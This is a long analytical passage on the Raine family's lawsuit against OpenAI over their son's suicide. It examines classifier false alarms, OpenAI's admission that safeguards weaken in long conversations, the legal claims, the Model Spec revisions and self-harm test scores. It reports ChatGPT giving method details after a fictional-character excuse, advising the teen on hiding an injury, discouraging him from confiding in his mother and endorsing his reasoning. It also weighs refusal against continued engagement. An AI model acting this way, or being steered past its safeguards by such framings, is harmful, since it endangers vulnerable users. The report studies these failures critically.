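| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 64% |

With the low threshold, seven out of eight flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in a hundred users who show no signs of planning suicide. There are so many of these users that the wrong flags outnumber all the people who do show signs. With the high threshold, most flags are correct, but the classifier misses 420,000 more people who show signs.

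OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate of 0.15 percent also depends on software that produces false alarms, and the company warned that the figure might change significantly.

Because these messages are so rare, the accuracy figure in the complaint is also weak evidence that OpenAI's classifier catches them. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI documentation puts the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8 percent. But OpenAI estimates that only 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so on ordinary traffic a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95 percent of the time. Judging the classifier requires knowing how many dangerous messages it misses.

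How low the threshold should be depends on the action that follows. Showing a hotline number to eight million people who don't need it would be a nuisance, but perhaps an acceptable one. Calling the police or a parent about them would do real harm. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flagged user's conversations, the low threshold in this example would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers, and the high one about 2,300.

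Requiring several flags before taking a more serious step would help avoid acting on false alarms. Imagine that a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages, at random. Of the people who send 100 harmless messages in a week, almost one in ten would get at least one flag, but fewer than one in 6,000 would get three or more. Real false alarms are less random. A novelist writing about suicide or a student training as a counselor could collect dozens of flags in a week, so someone would still have to look at the conversations before contacting a family.

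By this standard, Adam's account was not a borderline case. If the complaint's figures are right, it had more than 20 flags a week by April and a total of 23 messages that scored above 90 percent, though some of those messages may have been ChatGPT's own. Although the risk of false alarms is a good reason not to call a parent over one ambiguous sentence, it is a poor reason to do nothing about an account like his. The number of similar accounts that spring is not public, so it is impossible to say how many people OpenAI would have needed to review them all.

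## OpenAI's admission, its defense and the state of the lawsuit

The idea that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations comes from one paragraph of OpenAI's statement of August 26, 2025. Three months later, the company's lawyers gave the court a different account, centered on Adam's history and conduct. The Raines' lawyers use the August paragraph as evidence against OpenAI but also dismiss it as a distraction.

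### The statement of August 26, 2025

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that it had "learned over time" that they can be less reliable in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline number when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

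OpenAI's general claim is that safeguards erode over a long conversation, but its example would also fit a model with the same small risk of failure in every reply. Such a model would usually answer well at first, because most of its replies are good, and would eventually give a bad reply. OpenAI probably did mean erosion, since it wrote of safety training degrading. But someone who had seen several failures late in long conversations, without checking whether the failure rate rose, could have written the same example.

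OpenAI also did not say which "parts" of the training degrade. In its example, ChatGPT makes a referral at first but later gives an answer that "goes against our safeguards", which could mean that it leaves out a hotline number or that it provides instructions. Those two safeguards behaved differently in Adam's conversations, where ChatGPT continued to make referrals for some time after it had begun to give out dangerous information.

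The phrase "a long period of time" could describe one very long conversation or months of separate ones. OpenAI then said it wanted the model to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. That is almost the opposite problem, because in a long conversation a great deal of earlier text may be affecting the model's replies, while in a new one the model may lack the earlier text that indicated the risk.

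OpenAI separately admitted that its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content, but it did not attribute this to conversation length. A harmful reply reaches a user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. Even if long conversations fully explained why ChatGPT wrote dangerous replies to Adam, there would have to be another explanation for why OpenAI's software delivered them.

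The company published no data with the statement. It did not say after how many messages the safeguards begin to weaken, why they weaken, when it discovered the problem, or which model was affected. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default earlier that month, and OpenAI reported that the new model gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies. It did not give separate figures for short and long conversations, so the improvement could be limited to short ones.

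OpenAI did not mention Adam either, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned. When a reporter asked about the lawsuit the next day, a spokesperson repeated the sentence about degrading almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The spokesperson added that the company was still reviewing the filing. OpenAI described a general limitation of ChatGPT and did not say that this limitation had affected Adam's conversations.

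A company has little reason to invent a defect in its product on the day a family sues over it, so OpenAI had presumably seen something real. But an unintended technical weakness is also a more comfortable explanation for the company than a bad decision about the rules. OpenAI's statement is a good reason to look for erosion in the safeguards, but it gives almost no indication of how large the effect is. Six months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and promised details in the coming weeks.

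### The admission as evidence of what OpenAI knew

Edelson PC amended the complaint in October 2025 and cited the weakening of safeguards in four of the seven claims. Two of these are strict liability claims, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product no matter how careful it was. For the negligence claims, the family has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

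| Claim | Main argument | Use of the degradation account |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: design defect | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits. | Consumers expect safety features not to "degrade" during normal use. |
| Strict liability: failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers that it knew about or could have known about. | None; the firm relies on the rule changes and other warning signs. |
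| Negligence: design defect | A careful company would have tested more and built in hard stops. | OpenAI knew of the problem and still marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. |
| Negligence: failure to warn | A careful company would have told users and parents about the risks. | The warning should have covered safeguards that degrade in normal conversations. |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and deceptive. | None |
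| Wrongful death | OpenAI owes the parents for their own losses. | None |
| Survival action | The parents can pursue the claims that Adam could have brought had he lived. | OpenAI knowingly kept a dangerous system on the market. |

The admission most simply supports the consumer-expectations argument, because that argument doesn't depend on whether or when OpenAI knew of the problem. If safeguards weaken during ordinary use and an ordinary user would not expect that, the design may be defective. The family would still have to show that the safeguards weakened in Adam's conversations and that this contributed to his death.

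When OpenAI learned of the weakness is crucial to the arguments about negligence and warnings. Edelson PC contends that OpenAI either discovered it while testing GPT-4o before the May 2024 release or learned of it in the months that followed, and then concealed it. Both are possible, but "learned over time" is also consistent with a discovery in the summer of 2025, after Adam had died. In that case, OpenAI could not have warned his parents, although they could still argue that better testing would have revealed the weakness. As Edelson PC describes California law, the duty to warn under strict liability covers dangers that were "known or knowable" when the company distributed the product.

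The firm also argues that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit showed that the company had probably tested GPT-4o on single questions. OpenAI's statement appeared the same day as the lawsuit, which may well have prompted it, but the timing doesn't establish how long the company had known about the flaw.

The firm also argues that OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o despite knowing about the weakness. This is easier to support for the period after August 2025. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI withdrew the model when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users who missed it. The model was still available in October, according to the complaint, and the company had not restricted minors' access to it. These facts support the family's request for a court order to change the product more than a claim about Adam, who had died months earlier.

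Edelson PC argues that the missing warning would have enabled Adam's parents to prevent or monitor his use of ChatGPT, but that would depend on where it appeared. His parents regarded the chatbot as a study tool, and a sentence about long conversations on a company help page would probably not have reached them. A message sent to parents when a teenager opened an account might have reached them.

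### Why the plaintiffs also call degradation a distraction

In the same complaint, Edelson PC concedes that the degradation of safeguards is "certainly an issue with ChatGPT". But the firm calls the degradation account "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem", which it says was OpenAI's removal of a rule against conversations about self-harm.

Civil courts generally let plaintiffs plead alternative theories, especially early in a case, when the defendant still holds most of the evidence. Both theories can also be true, because the family has to prove only that a defect was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, and a death can have more than one such factor.

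Edelson PC combines the two into what it calls a "foreseeable and deadly feedback loop". On this theory, an instruction never to quit the conversation kept Adam talking, the longer conversations weakened the safeguards, and he then got worse replies while the instruction still kept him talking. The theory is coherent, and it would make OpenAI responsible for the length of the conversations as well as what happened in them. But it also implies that ChatGPT's early replies were much safer than its later ones, which fits poorly with the missing referral in December and the information about methods in January.

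The two theories conflict because safeguards can degrade only if they once worked, and the firm also alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

To support its claim for punitive damages, the family alleges that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Deliberately removing a protective rule would fit that description much better than failing to notice a technical weakness. The difference largely disappears if OpenAI knew about the weakness and did nothing, which is another reason why the date OpenAI learned of it matters so much to both sides.

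There is another legal reason to emphasize the rule. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a National Law Review commentary on the litigation, describes as unsettled whether courts can apply the usual tests for a design defect to language models. Developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to specific programming. A claim based on a gradual weakening that OpenAI has not explained is vulnerable to this argument. A written instruction with a publication date is much easier to challenge, although the family would still have to connect it to the replies Adam received.

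Conversation length may not be the only factor. Jay Edelson, the family's lead attorney, told CNBC that his team had tested several chatbots and found the problem worse in GPT-4o, and worse still in the paid version, Gizmodo reported. If those results hold up, they suggest a difference between products, but they would not show that the product became less safe as a conversation continued.

The remedies the family requests would help under either theory. Besides age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods, Edelson PC wants ChatGPT to refuse requests for such information in a way that users can't circumvent. It also asks for mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Restoring the old rule might not be enough, because if OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and training weakens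 in long conversations, the refusals could weaken too. Separate software that ended the conversation would not have this problem if it recognized the danger.

### OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, the company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but said his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI wrote in a post about the filing that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". The post contains nothing about safeguards weakening in long conversations.

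The company's best-known argument is that ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times. This fairly answers any suggestion that the chatbot never tried to protect him. It is also consistent with the August statement, because a model whose safeguards gradually weaken can make many referrals before they fail.

OpenAI also argued that Adam's risk of suicide long preceded his use of the chatbot. According to its filing, as reported by the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), he had told ChatGPT about "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" over several years, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers hardly dispute this, and they quote a message in which he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

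Raine's history is relevant to what caused his death, since he might have been in serious danger without ChatGPT, but it is much less relevant to why the safeguards failed. The safeguards are meant for people with such a history, and ChatGPT had been told about his, which was a reason for it to be more careful.

OpenAI also pointed to the people around Adam. In a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), it said he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to others, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored his "cries for help". The evidence for this is what a severely depressed teenager told a chatbot, and the people he meant may have missed hints rather than ignored him. After he said that his mother had failed to notice an injury, ChatGPT told him that such a moment "feels like confirmation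 of your worst fears", according to the complaint as quoted by Gizmodo. If he was finding it hard to get help from other people, a reply like that would probably have discouraged him from trying again.

Finally, OpenAI blamed Adam's use of ChatGPT. To the extent that his death had any "cause", the company argued, it was his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, as quoted by the nonprofit Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI pointed out that, in its terms, it prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information. Its lawyers also said he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

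Of these arguments, the claim that Adam disguised his purpose bears most directly on how the safeguards failed. The March 21 exchange partly supports it, because Adam claimed to be writing about a character, but ChatGPT had suggested a fictional purpose shortly before. On April 11, ChatGPT kept answering after he had made his real purpose clear, so a disguise cannot explain those answers.

OpenAI would have difficulty defending the word "unforeseeable" because, by its own account, it had been training its models since early 2023 to respond to users who write about hurting themselves. It might argue more narrowly that it could not have foreseen someone evading the safeguards so persistently. The terms of use raise separate legal questions, such as whether they bind a 16-year-old or limit his parents' own claims, but they don't explain why the model replied as it did.

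Jay Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported. He also said that the company could not explain Adam's final hours, when by his account the chatbot gave a "pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. But his firm's complaint dates the offer of a note to at least the day before. His main point still holds, because none of OpenAI's publicly reported arguments explains the replies of April 11, apart from the general possibility in the August statement that safeguards may degrade.

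OpenAI publicly described the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a known weakness, but in court it emphasizes referrals, Adam's history and misuse. The family's lawyers have the most to gain from that admission, yet they prefer to blame a decision about the rules. Neither side's main argument depends on proving that the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, so neither has much reason to test the idea carefully.

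### The coordinated cases

In November 2025, lawyers for the plaintiffs in seven newer suits asked the California courts to group their cases with the Raines'. California allows this for similar complex cases in different counties, so that one judge can manage the exchange of evidence and rule on shared legal questions. The lawyers argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, and said they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in each.

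OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the lawsuits. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) does not include their reasons, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the seven other plaintiffs, so coordination presumably risked delaying their case. Judge Stephen Murphy ruled against Raine and the bank on February 3, 2026, and the joint case became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits after the hearing, but the written order covers 12 because the judge left out one for which he had not received proper notice.

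Murphy's pause barred the parties from filing motions to force the release of evidence and from continuing to dispute whether the complaints were legally sufficient, but they still had to negotiate in good faith over evidence already requested. The pause delayed any court dispute over OpenAI's internal records, which are the evidence most likely to show when the company noticed that its safeguards weakened. Later that month, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerged in court.

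The litigation has grown since then. At a July 24, 2026, hearing in San Francisco, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge began planning for litigation that could last years. The court has appointed Rachel Lanier as one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to an undated Lanier Law Firm announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, which puts the number of coordinated suits at 19.

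In another case, a federal judge ruled that a similar suit pending in state court was not enough reason to halt a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June. Also on October 14, four more people or families filed suits in San Francisco, and the organization representing them expected those cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

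No court has yet found what caused ChatGPT's safeguards to fail in Adam's conversations, and as of mid-October 2026 there was no public report of a trial date in his parents' case. Before a jury can consider the cause, the courts may first have to settle several basic questions that National Law Review outlined in May, including whether ChatGPT is a product. Product liability law does not normally cover services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the plaintiff had objected to specific features of its design.

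OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defense is unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review, because the plaintiffs are attacking the chatbot's design. Another possible defense is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. The court in the Character Technologies case was not prepared to accept this argument at an early stage, but no appeals court has settled the question.

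A verdict might not reveal whether the safeguards weakened. A jury could find GPT-4o defectively designed without saying whether the defect was a bad rule, a weakness in long conversations or a tendency to accept excuses. It could also find for OpenAI because it doubted that ChatGPT caused the death, and never decide why the safeguards failed. Evidence gathered before trial may be more informative. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to demand OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and the records of its attempts to make the model misbehave. If those include dated tests of GPT-4o in long conversations, they could show how much its safeguards weakened and when OpenAI found out.

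## The written rules for conversations about suicide

The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, blame OpenAI's written rules more than any weakening of safeguards. They argue that the company once required ChatGPT to refuse all discussion of suicide, ordered it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and loosened the rules again in February 2025. On this account, ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI designed it to, and would have done so in a conversation of any length. The rules, which OpenAI has published, were stricter than the complaint suggests, but they had gaps that OpenAI filled only after the family sued.

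### The rules before Adam's death

OpenAI's earliest published guidelines date from July 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT. The company later published them as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. It used them in fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good and bad replies. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had to decline requests for inappropriate content. In the passage that Edelson PC reproduces, OpenAI suggested the wording "I can't answer that" and listed seven kinds of inappropriate content, including self-harm, which it defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

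Edelson PC reads the passage as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A request for information about methods probably fell under the definition, but Adam's first messages fit it poorly. When he wrote that he felt numb, or that it calmed him to know suicide was possible, he wasn't asking for content. The firm also calls the refusals "hard stops", but the passage doesn't mention ending a conversation. A user who received "I can't answer that" could have sent another message immediately.

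ChatGPT also probably stopped refusing these conversations before May 2024, because OpenAI says it began training its models to give supportive replies in early 2023. If that date is right, the move from refusing to engaging began more than a year before GPT-4o's launch and was not a last-minute change for it.

OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024) on May 8, five days before it released GPT-4o. The *Model Spec* distinguishes rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. One rule was that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the example given, a user asks about suicide methods. The correct reply declines to provide them and turns to the user's difficulties, while the incorrect reply starts listing methods.

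Edelson PC objects to a default instruction for conversations in which users raised mental health problems. The model was supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where applicable, but not "change or quit the conversation". Immediately afterward, OpenAI referred back to its earlier rule against enabling self-harm, so Edelson PC is wrong that OpenAI included the ban "only after" telling ChatGPT to stay.

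In the version of February 12, 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced rules and defaults with levels of authority. It gave the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm "Platform" authority, the top level, which overrides all the others. The guidance on mental health, which now read "never change or quit the conversation", had only "User" authority, so the ban took precedence if the two conflicted.

Edelson PC says that this version weakened the rules by moving suicide and self-harm from a list of "disallowed content" to the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". But the May 2024 version had no such list. The firm also complains that ChatGPT had to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only "take extra care" over suicide, though both bans had Platform authority. It quotes OpenAI's aim of maximizing users' autonomy but omits the condition "To the extent it is safe and feasible".

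The new heading does sound weaker, and the placement may have had a practical effect. For content on the restricted list, such as dangerous technical information, OpenAI ruled out exceptions for informational or historical purposes. The passage on self-harm included no such sentence, so it did not explicitly exclude a fictional purpose. However, the restricted list also covered "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people. Detailed instructions like those Adam received on March 21 arguably broke both rules.

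### Whether the instructions contradicted one another

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the "impossible task" of continuing to discuss self-harm without enabling it, and of refusing requests about suicide without asking whether a request was really about suicide.

The first half of this argument is weak, because a model can withhold dangerous information without changing the conversation. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI included an approved sample reply to a user who asks about methods. The model refuses, tells the user that people care, recommends a trusted person or a professional, gives the 988 number and ends by offering to listen. OpenAI also gave examples of changing the conversation, such as replying "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and proposing another subject.

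Edelson PC's claim about intentions is better supported, though overstated. OpenAI did tell the model to "assume best intentions" when a request was ambiguous, but only outside a set of limits called "Stay in bounds", which included the ban on enabling self-harm. The prohibition on asking users about their intent came from a passage on illicit behavior, such as building a bomb, and covered requests that no other rule disallowed. Even if the model had found two Platform-level instructions in conflict, OpenAI had told it to "default to inaction", which here would have meant not answering.

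The firm also alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence and presume innocence "with each new interaction". But in the published text, OpenAI asked the model to consider a user's history where available and, when it was unclear whether the user had changed the subject, to lean toward treating earlier messages as relevant. Under these instructions, Adam's statements that he was going to kill himself should have counted against his later claim to be building a character, if the model still had access to those statements.

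One passage does support the plaintiffs. In it, OpenAI accepted that the model might give information under one framing that it would refuse under another. In its example, a shop owner asks how shoplifters operate, and the model answers even though a thief could use the same information. The company classed this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which resembles its later defense in court. A model trained to accept an innocent framing of one subject may well accept similar framings of others, even where the rules do not allow it.

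Under the February text, though, many of ChatGPT's worst replies were violations. ChatGPT answered technical questions about Adam's preparations, although it was prohibited from enabling self-harm. It was also required to advise anyone in imminent danger to seek immediate help, but on the last night it asked him only to talk to it. OpenAI had also told it to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", which is hard to reconcile with telling Adam that his reasoning about when to die made complete sense. The claim that ChatGPT behaved as designed is plausible as an explanation of why it continued the conversation, but not of why it gave the instructions it did.

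### From written rules to a trained model

The plaintiffs' argument is more persuasive as a claim about training. OpenAI intended the first Model Spec partly as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who prepare examples for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The document sets out levels of authority, but the model learns only tendencies, and a tendency to be warm and keep talking may sometimes outweigh a tendency to refuse.

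ChatGPT's pattern of answering Adam's technical questions and then offering to be there for him looks a little like this. OpenAI's sample reply ends with a similar offer, but only after a refusal. ChatGPT may have learned to offer support more reliably than it learned to refuse. OpenAI could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training includes examples that penalize leaving the conversation, then comparing how often each gives out dangerous information.

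It is unclear how much any version of the Model Spec affected the model Adam used. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts of it came from guidance already used in training. The model launched five days later therefore could not have been trained on the complete text. In February 2025, the company again warned that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) still described the document as a "north star" that OpenAI was adjusting its systems toward.

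The dates of the model updates also weaken Edelson PC's claim that Adam's use of ChatGPT "skyrocketed" after the February revision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o on November 20, January 29 and March 27, but none in February. The revision, published on February 12, can't explain why ChatGPT was already giving Adam information about methods in January, and the next listed update came late in the period when his use was growing rapidly.

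The revision may still have had an effect. OpenAI may have trained the January version on a draft of the new rules, and it may have made changes it didn't list. But the family would need internal training records to show that the revision changed ChatGPT's behavior. Adam's increased use of ChatGPT afterward is not enough, particularly since his condition was also deteriorating.

OpenAI replaced the model on March 27, between March 21 and April 11, the dates of the main evidence that the safeguards weakened. It described the new version as better at following instructions, and said early testers found it better at understanding what users implied. That change, rather than the length of the conversation, could have made the model more compliant with dangerous requests. The update can't explain everything, because on March 24, three days before it, ChatGPT advised Adam on hiding an injury. OpenAI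 could compare the two versions by giving each the same messages many times.

The notes also show that on April 25, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. That update therefore could not have affected his conversations, though GPT-4o may already have been too agreeable.

### The revisions since the lawsuit

OpenAI (2025) dated another version of the Model Spec April 11, the day Adam died, so it came too late to affect him. In the first revision after the lawsuit, dated September 12, 2025, OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority "Root" and changed its recommended style of refusal to "safe completion". It expected this style to make replies near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. Later revisions relate more closely to what went wrong in Adam's conversations.

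| Date of revision | What OpenAI added | Related failure in Adam's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2025 | A section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance | ChatGPT advised him against opening up to his mother. |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17: refuse to help conceal harm or take part in substance misuse, and encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults | It advised him on hiding an injury and helped him get alcohol without his parents' knowledge. |
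| October 29, 2026 | Guidance on using conversations and memories to understand people's intentions | It accepted his claim to be building a character. |

In October 2025, OpenAI also extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In August 2026, it clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which reorganized the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the guidance on context as a new subsection. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar."

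These additions suggest a better criticism of the earlier rules than the one in the complaint. OpenAI's instructions to support users and to withhold dangerous information were compatible, but its rules had no section on chatbots that come between users and their families until six months after Adam's death, and no principles for teenagers until two months after that. In the spring of 2025, a reply that drew a boy away from his mother without mentioning a method broke the rules less obviously than instructions for suicide would have. It still went against OpenAI's general approach, because the company's sample replies recommended talking to a friend or relative.

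OpenAI has also moved away from assuming good intentions in dangerous situations. It now says that a seemingly ordinary request "may carry a very different meaning" after earlier signs of distress, and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize possible harmful intent from context and refuse. However, OpenAI does not announce a return to the flat refusals of 2022 in its release notes for the 2025 and August 2026 revisions.

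### Refusal or continued support

Whether OpenAI should have returned to its earlier rules is partly a clinical question. According to Edelson PC, a group of clinicians published an open letter on September 17, 2025, that differed from OpenAI in its recommendation. They wrote that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately reply that it is not human and can't give the support the user needs. The reply would then ask the user to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text 988.

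OpenAI had listed a very similar reply as a mistake. In both the 2024 and February 2025 versions, a user says they might kill themselves. One of the incorrect replies begins, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", and then gives the hotline number. The approved reply gives the same hotline, but first expresses sympathy and encourages the user to reach out to a friend, relative or counselor.

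There are good reasons to hand the user over to a person quickly. A chatbot can't visit someone, remove a danger from a room or stay with them overnight. Every further reply is another chance to make a mistake, and a user who finds sympathy in a chatbot at three in the morning may not wake a parent. Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts, and ChatGPT thanked him for his trust. A reply that insisted on involving another person might have helped him more than a sympathetic one.

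The same exchange shows the danger of refusing. If ChatGPT was the only one he had told, "I can't answer that" would have closed off the only place he was talking about it. Someone disclosing suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a refusal as a rejection and tell nobody else. He may also learn to avoid words that trigger refusals, which would make the danger harder to detect. Ending a conversation does not stop a user from starting another or switching to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

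OpenAI's approach has professional support too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognizing distress, responding with care and guiding people to offline help. It says the resulting update produced 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behavior. That figure measures how closely the model followed OpenAI's policy, not whether users were safer. Edelson PC cites no trial of the clinicians' message either, so neither side has shown which approach prevents more deaths.

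The disagreement is narrower than it appears in the lawsuit. The clinicians' recommended message includes a hotline and a suggestion to contact someone, not just "I can't answer that". OpenAI's rules have required the model to withhold methods and provide crisis resources since 2024. The remaining dispute is whether the chatbot should keep talking after it has done so. There is a reasonable argument that it should for a single evening, but several weeks of such conversations with a 16-year-old are much harder to defend when no adult knows about them.

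### What a constant rule can explain

If a rule applies from the first message, ChatGPT should give similar replies to similar messages in December and in April. The instruction to stay in the conversation could explain ChatGPT's persistence, because ChatGPT never tried to end any of the quoted exchanges in either month. The instruction does not explain the missing referral in December, since the version of the Model Spec then in force told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support.

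A constant rule can also lead to worse replies if the user's messages change. Acknowledging someone's feelings and helping him explore them is harmless when he writes about loneliness but dangerous when he writes about a plan to die, as Adam increasingly did. Some of the deterioration in April, especially the replies in which ChatGPT wrote approvingly of his reasoning, could therefore have happened without the safeguards weakening.

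This explanation fits the technical questions less well, because ChatGPT needed an excuse to answer them in March but not in April. The rule didn't change between those months, so it can't explain the difference, but chance, the March 27 update or erosion of the safeguards could. The rule may still have contributed indirectly by prolonging the conversations.

Edelson PC itself also blames the length of conversations. It acknowledges that OpenAI still prohibited enabling self-harm in February 2025, but says the company knew the prohibition was ineffective, partly because ChatGPT's guardrails "deteriorated during multi-turn exchanges". If that is why the prohibition failed, the written rules alone cannot explain the failure.

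OpenAI had written a rule against something like the weakening of safeguards over a long conversation. In the February 2025 version, it told the model not to let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interpreted higher-level principles. If months of intimate conversation did make ChatGPT more likely to answer Adam's last questions, it was departing from its instructions.

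## Safety tests on single questions and on long conversations

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to follow its rules on self-harm throughout a conversation, and a developer can test for this before releasing a model. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mainly on isolated questions, which the model handled perfectly, and so missed how badly it did in longer conversations. The scores the firm cites reflect poorly on GPT-4o, but they do not measure how much its safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

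### How a developer tests self-harm safety

A developer puts together a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, gives each one to the model and records the reply. A second language model usually grades the replies against the company's policy, because there are too many for people to read. The score is the percentage of replies that the grader accepts. A model that refused everything would score very well, so developers also check how often the model refuses harmless questions, such as one about suicide prevention research.

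OpenAI calls its measure "not_unsafe". It counts replies without disallowed content, so a curt refusal that offered no comfort could presumably pass.

Even a model that passes all 300 prompts in a test could still have a true failure rate close to 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 acceptable replies in a row and a grader that almost never accepts a bad one.

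Single-question tests also leave out who is asking. RAND's 2025 study of ChatGPT and two rivals used this design, which works well for comparing chatbots because each gets exactly the same question. But a factual question about medication may deserve a plain answer when a nursing student asks it and a very different one when the user described a suicide attempt the day before, and a grader who sees only the question can't tell these users apart.

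### GPT-4o's two scores

Edelson PC's evidence comes from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2025. According to the firm, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on "self-harm/instructions" when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The firm says the card suggested "for the first time" that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on single prompts.

OpenAI had introduced the newer test in July. It had also published the 73.5 percent figure two days before the GPT-5 card, in a report on two models that anyone can download. That report, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), compares them with GPT-4o and with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The newer test separates users' intent to harm themselves from instructions for doing so, two categories that the older test combined.

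| Model | Older test, both categories | Newer test, intent | Newer test, instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

Edelson PC describes these as success rates for "identifying" self-harm content, but OpenAI graded the models' replies, not whether they detected the danger. A model can detect the danger and still give an unsafe reply, as ChatGPT did on Adam's last night. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

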